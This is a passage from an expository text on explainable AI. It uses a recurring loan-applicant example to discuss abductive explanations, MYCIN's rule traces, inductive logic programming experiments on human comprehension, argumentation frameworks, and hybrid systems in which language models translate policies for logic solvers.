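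An auditor could discover this by checking whether age is relevant or by looking at the corrected scores, which are 1/2 for income and 1/2 for age. The applicant is unlikely to have access to either. A rule that lenders must disclose every abductive explanation would protect her, but it could overwhelm her if there were 30 of them.

Images make both problems worse. A single pixel means almost nothing to a person, and the explanations of handwritten digits kept about 500 pixels. Fixing larger patches would shorten the list, but the rest of the picture could still be meaningless speckle. Excluding such pictures would require a formula that describes which pictures are realistic, and Narodytska and colleagues warn that writing one may not be possible for images.

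It is hard to tell from these studies how much any of this matters to users. The solver checks, the nuSHAP comparison and the measurements of explanation length did not involve people using the explanations. An obvious test would be to have people predict the model's output for new cases, as Jalali and colleagues did. With an abductive explanation, they could be certain of the output for any new case with the same listed values, but could not determine it for other cases. Explanations for the German credit data list nine values on average, and new cases might rarely match all nine exactly. Explanations that allow ranges of values would probably do better.

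### A guaranteed decision without guaranteed confidence

Many models output a probability as well as a decision, but an ordinary abductive explanation guarantees only the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* examines this gap in boosted trees, including one case from a census dataset where the model made a prediction with 98% confidence. The abductive explanation listed five features, but another input with the same five values would get the same prediction with only 51% confidence. A loan officer could easily assume that such an explanation also guarantees a confident prediction.

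The paper measures this with the lowest confidence among all inputs that match an explanation. To raise that minimum, the paper changes one step of the deletion algorithm. The new version calculates how low the model's score could fall and frees a feature only if the score would stay above a chosen threshold. For the census case, this produced a six-feature explanation with a guaranteed confidence of 89%. It kept only three of the original five features, so adding one more feature to the first explanation would not have produced it.

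The experiments covered 100 cases from each class in four datasets. The largest dataset, on spam email, had 57 features. For one of its two classes, the model's average confidence was 92%, but ordinary explanations guaranteed an average of only 52%. Requiring every matching input to keep at least 75% of the original score raised the guaranteed average to 89% and lengthened the average explanation from about 13 features to 19.

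A stronger guarantee does not always require a longer explanation. Depending on the dataset and class, the program found an equally short explanation with a higher guaranteed confidence for between 1% and 34% of cases. This is another reason for a lender not to send out the first abductive explanation its solver finds.

Unlike the sample-based and probabilistic repairs, this one gives up no rigour, because the guarantee still covers every input. But the explanation is longer and harder to compute, and someone has to choose another threshold. The least confident input may also be one that could never occur, in which case the extra features are unnecessary. And the confidence is the model's own estimate, so if the model is overconfident, its explanations will guarantee a high confidence that is unwarranted.

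## What do systems that reason in logic offer as explanations?

An abductive explanation describes a learned model from outside, and the model need not contain any logic. Other systems use logic to reach their conclusions, so the steps that led to a decision can serve as its explanation.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN, the medical prototype of the 1970s, worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about identity, then tried to establish their conditions, asking the doctor for facts when needed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program states that its current goal is to find the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the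 rule it is trying. Under that rule, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for one family of bacteria.

If the doctor asks WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and shows that the category will help to identify the organism. HOW moves down a level and shows how MYCIN established a fact. It cites rule 27 for one of the three facts and the doctor's answer to question 11 for another.

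The program can do this because it keeps a record of every goal, the rules it tried for each one, and the condition at which a rule failed. The explanations are faithful, since they come from the rules and the record that produced the advice. But they can leave out something the user needs. Suppose a lender's system has two rules. One approves people with an income and a good credit history, and the other approves people with an income and collateral. For the applicant who has none of these, both rules fail at their first condition. A record of the failures would mention only her income, although she would also need a good credit history or collateral to get the loan.

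### The reasons behind the rules

The larger gap appeared when researchers tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discusses the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason, so MYCIN could only repeat the rule. Doctors who followed such rules often couldn't justify them either.

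The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead a student. A doctor who asks about alcoholism before steroids may have a medical reason, but MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which depended only on when people had entered them. The rules also left some knowledge unstated. Some checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children are not alcoholics, but MYCIN had no record of that assumption.

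Clancey proposed storing the reasons separately. A demonstration program covered MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It linked the evidence in each rule to a step in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program's explanation for a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more vulnerable to infection.

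A justification can be false and still help people remember a rule. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) thought the justification for a rule should record the shortcomings of the previous version and how people had used that version. He no longer thought of a justification as an objective proof that the rule is correct. A loan applicant may accept that the lender applied its income rule correctly and still want to know why seasonal wages don't count as stable income. The system can explain this only if somebody at the lender wrote the reason down.

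### Learning a rule about relations

Writing rules by hand takes experts a long time. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns them from examples. The learner starts with background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and looks for a set of rules H such that

B and H together imply every example in E⁺ and no example in E⁻.

Suppose a second lender accepts guarantors, people who promise to repay if the borrower doesn't. It has decided four cases.

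| Applicant | Background facts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her mother guarantees the loan and has a stable income | Approve (positive) |
| Eve | Her uncle guarantees the loan and has a stable income | Approve (positive) |
| Cleo | Her father guarantees the loan; her mother has a stable income | Refuse (negative) |
| Gil | His father has a stable income; nobody guarantees the loan | Refuse (negative) |

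Some ILP systems fill in templates such as

P(A) ← Q(A, B), R(B)

which means that A has property P if A is related by Q to some B that has property R. If Q is "has as a relative" and R is "has a stable income", the rule wrongly approves Cleo and Gil. If Q is "has as a guarantor", it gets all four cases right: the lender approves an applicant if somebody guarantees the loan and that same person has a stable income.

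A list of feature scores can't express "that same person". Suppose the lender's table has one column for whether a relative guarantees the loan and another for whether a relative has a stable income. Ana and Cleo both have "yes" in each column, so any model that uses only these columns must treat them alike, and SHAP would give them the same scores. The lender could add a column for "has a guarantor with a stable income", but then a person would have written the rule.

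Scoring individual facts also fails to show whether a decision needs all of them or just one. Ana's approval needs two facts, that her mother guarantees the loan and that her mother has an income. If approval has a total score of 1, each fact gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Each would also get 1/2 if either fact alone were enough.

Rules in logic can also refer to themselves. A lender might accept a guarantor who has no income but has an acceptable guarantor of his own. This chain of guarantors can be any length, so no table with a fixed set of columns can cover every case.

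### Do people learn from the learned rules?

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner improves the performance of people who study those symbols. Thirty years later, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, reported the first experiment to show ultra-strong learning. The paper defined a program's comprehensibility as the share of questions that people answer correctly after studying it.

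In the experiment, 43 students with a good background in the logic programming language Prolog had to work out which pairs of invented chemicals would react. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", with meaningless codes in place of "mother" and "father". One group of 22 first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The other 21 in that group averaged 1.8 correct answers out of seven, which rose to 5.2 after they saw the rules that an ILP system had learned. Practice doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because a second group that saw the rules immediately averaged 4.3.

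This shows that people can use a correct rule they couldn't find themselves, but not that the rules would help someone who can't read Prolog. Short rules were not always easy either. In a companion experiment with 78 students, scores were lowest for the definition of "ancestor", which is brief but refers to itself, and only 32 students recognized what it meant.

Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people were taught a disguised version of noughts and crosses, where players capture territories on islands. An ILP system had learned how to win in one, two or three moves. All participants studied worked examples, and half also saw explanations based on the learned rules, in words and pictures.

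Among 58 people recruited online, the explanations made no difference to performance on wins in one move, significantly improved it on wins in two, and significantly reduced it on wins in three. Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One is that applying the rule must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The rule for winning in one move amounts to "make a winning move", so it saves no effort.

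The other limit concerns how many possible programs a learner would have to search. With m templates, p basic concepts and at most j conditions per rule, the number of programs with n rules is at most

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

The game had four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions per rule. That allows about 1,000 programs with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. Winning in three moves takes seven rules. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle two rules and a group of students could handle four.

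These limits fit the results, but they came from the same experiment they are meant to explain. The effects also appeared clearly in only one of five samples. Three earlier groups had played ordinary noughts and crosses, which many already knew well, and the student group was very small. The harm is still a useful warning for a lender, because the explanation of the three-move strategy was correct, yet people who half-learned it played worse than people who had never seen it.

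Teaching concepts in order of increasing complexity may help people understand them. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022), people taught in this order understood more, and some rediscovered the strategy of splitting a problem into smaller ones.

Early experiments of this kind used hand-written templates to turn the learned programs into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) replaced the templates with language models that interpret the program, summarize it and score the draft explanations. It compared people who taught themselves, people who read these explanations and people who read short explanations written by experts, and concluded that the generated explanations are not yet good enough for teaching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which scientists taught by an AI system would have to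 solve problems they could not solve before.

### Arguments, attacks and replies

Explanations based on argumentation are designed to let the applicant respond, which a rule trace does not allow. The basic framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which others.

Take the applicant who lacks only an income, (0,1,1), and has signed a contract for a job that starts next month. There are three arguments:

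- A: The lender should refuse her, because she has no stable income.
- B: She has a signed contract, so she will have a stable income. (This attacks A.)
- C: The lender counts a job only once the probation period is over. (This attacks B.)

A program can decide cautiously which arguments to accept by computing the grounded extension. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Here it accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A, so the refusal stands. If the applicant shows that her employer has waived the probation period, this adds an argument, D, which attacks C. The program now accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A.

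A dispute tree presents the same reasoning as an argument between two sides. The lender's refusal is at the root, each objection is a branch, and the reply is beneath it. The system can turn the tree into a dialogue by giving its reason, waiting for the applicant to object, and answering with the next argument down. She learns that the probation period is the point to contest. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) notes that dispute trees often come with proofs that they establish the conclusion and that every argument in them is relevant to it. An explanation can also name a change that would reverse the result, such as removing C.

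The method can't settle every dispute. Suppose one credit bureau reports that she missed a payment and another reports that she paid on time. Each report attacks the other, so the grounded extension contains neither, and someone has to decide which bureau to believe.

Whether the dialogue is faithful depends on how the arguments relate to the system that makes the decision. Čyras and colleagues distinguish systems that use argumentation to decide, exact translations of other systems, and approximate translations. The exact translations they list cover tasks such as scheduling, planning and logic programming. One method translates the constraints on a factory timetable, so an attack can show which two jobs a manager should swap. For classifiers that were not built from arguments, they list only approximations, including one that extracts rules from a group of neural networks and builds arguments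 from them. A proof that an argument survives then applies only to the extracted rules, and the networks may have decided differently.

Even when a model is readable, argumentation can give better explanations than the model's own weights. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) shows that the weights of word patterns can give implausible explanations. It instead treats the patterns as arguments that support or attack one another, depending on which are more specific. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes argumentation as especially suitable for simulations whose agents already follow rules and for engineering models that need certification.

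### Networks that end in a rule

A hybrid system can leave perception to a neural network and the decision to logic. Suppose a lender receives scanned documents. One part of the network estimates the probability of each concept, such as "stable income", and the last part combines the concepts with a rule. Training needs smooth functions, so designers can replace "a AND b" with a·b, and "a OR b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The loan rule becomes

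score = x1 · (1 − (1 − x2)(1 − x3))

After training, a program can round the numbers and print an ordinary rule. This is clearer than the concept networks for birds, which identify a species from concepts, but not necessarily by a rule that anyone can state.

The printed rule may give a different decision from the network. If the scans give 0.6 for income, 0.6 for credit history and 0.2 for collateral, the score is 0.6 × 0.68, or about 0.41, so a network with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses the loan. Rounding the values first gives 1, 1 and 0, which describes an applicant with an income and a good credit history, and the rule approves the loan. The lender can avoid the mismatch by rounding before every decision, but then has to measure whether accuracy falls.

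Even then, the rule starts from the concepts, so it can't explain why the network classified a blurred payslip as "no stable income". That may be the mistake the applicant needs to find. The network may also have learned a concept that only partly matches its label. For example, it may detect a large employer's logo instead of a regular wage.

### Language models that call a solver

In another hybrid, a language model translates a question and the relevant documents into formulas, and a solver or proof checker does the reasoning. If the system always returns the solver's result, its answer depends on the proof, whereas we can't assume that a language model's answer depends on the explanation it writes for it.

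The weak point is the translation into logic, because a proof shows that a decision follows from the formula but not that the formula matches the policy. Suppose the lender's policy reads "a stable income and a good credit history or collateral". The lender means x1 AND (x2 OR x3), but the model writes (x1 AND x2) OR x3. An applicant with collateral and nothing else, (0,0,1), then gets the loan, along with a valid proof that she qualifies under the formula.

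Tests of answers can miss this kind of error because the two formulas give different answers for only two of the eight possible kinds of applicant. If a model translated 90% of policies correctly and made errors like this one in the rest, and all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, 97.5% of its answers would be right, even though 10% of its proofs would start from a mistranslated policy.

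A solver can help find such errors. The lender can ask for two separate translations and have the solver search for an applicant they treat differently. If it finds one, such as someone with collateral and no income, a member of staff only has to say whether that applicant should get a loan. If both translations contain the same mistake, the solver will not find it.

A proof can also be far too long for anyone to read. The proof for one loan fits in a few lines, but a solver that works through many combinations can produce a much longer one. A separate program can check it, as with certified explanations, but an applicant who asks for the reason would need a shorter account, which someone would have to check against the proof.

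### Who supplies the concepts?

The game experiment shows how much a readable rule can depend on the people who set up the learner. An earlier system, MIGO, started with only a way to make moves and a way to recognize wins. Its rule for winning in two moves was roughly to make a move after which the opponent can't win at once and has no reply that stops you from winning next. The researchers gave the newer system the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line with the third square empty. Its rule was to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Ai and colleagues calculated that the second rule takes less mental effort to apply, but they didn't compare the two rules in tests on people.

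In the experiment with 78 students, people also understood programs about family relations better when the programs used words such as "mother" instead of codes. The logic was the same in both versions, so the benefit came from the familiar words.

These systems support the claim that logic can let people check each step of a decision, and inductive logic programming (ILP) shows that a computer can learn rules about relations without experts writing them. But these checks don't cover how people defined the terms. For example, every proof can be valid even if the lender's definition of "stable income" excludes most seasonal workers.
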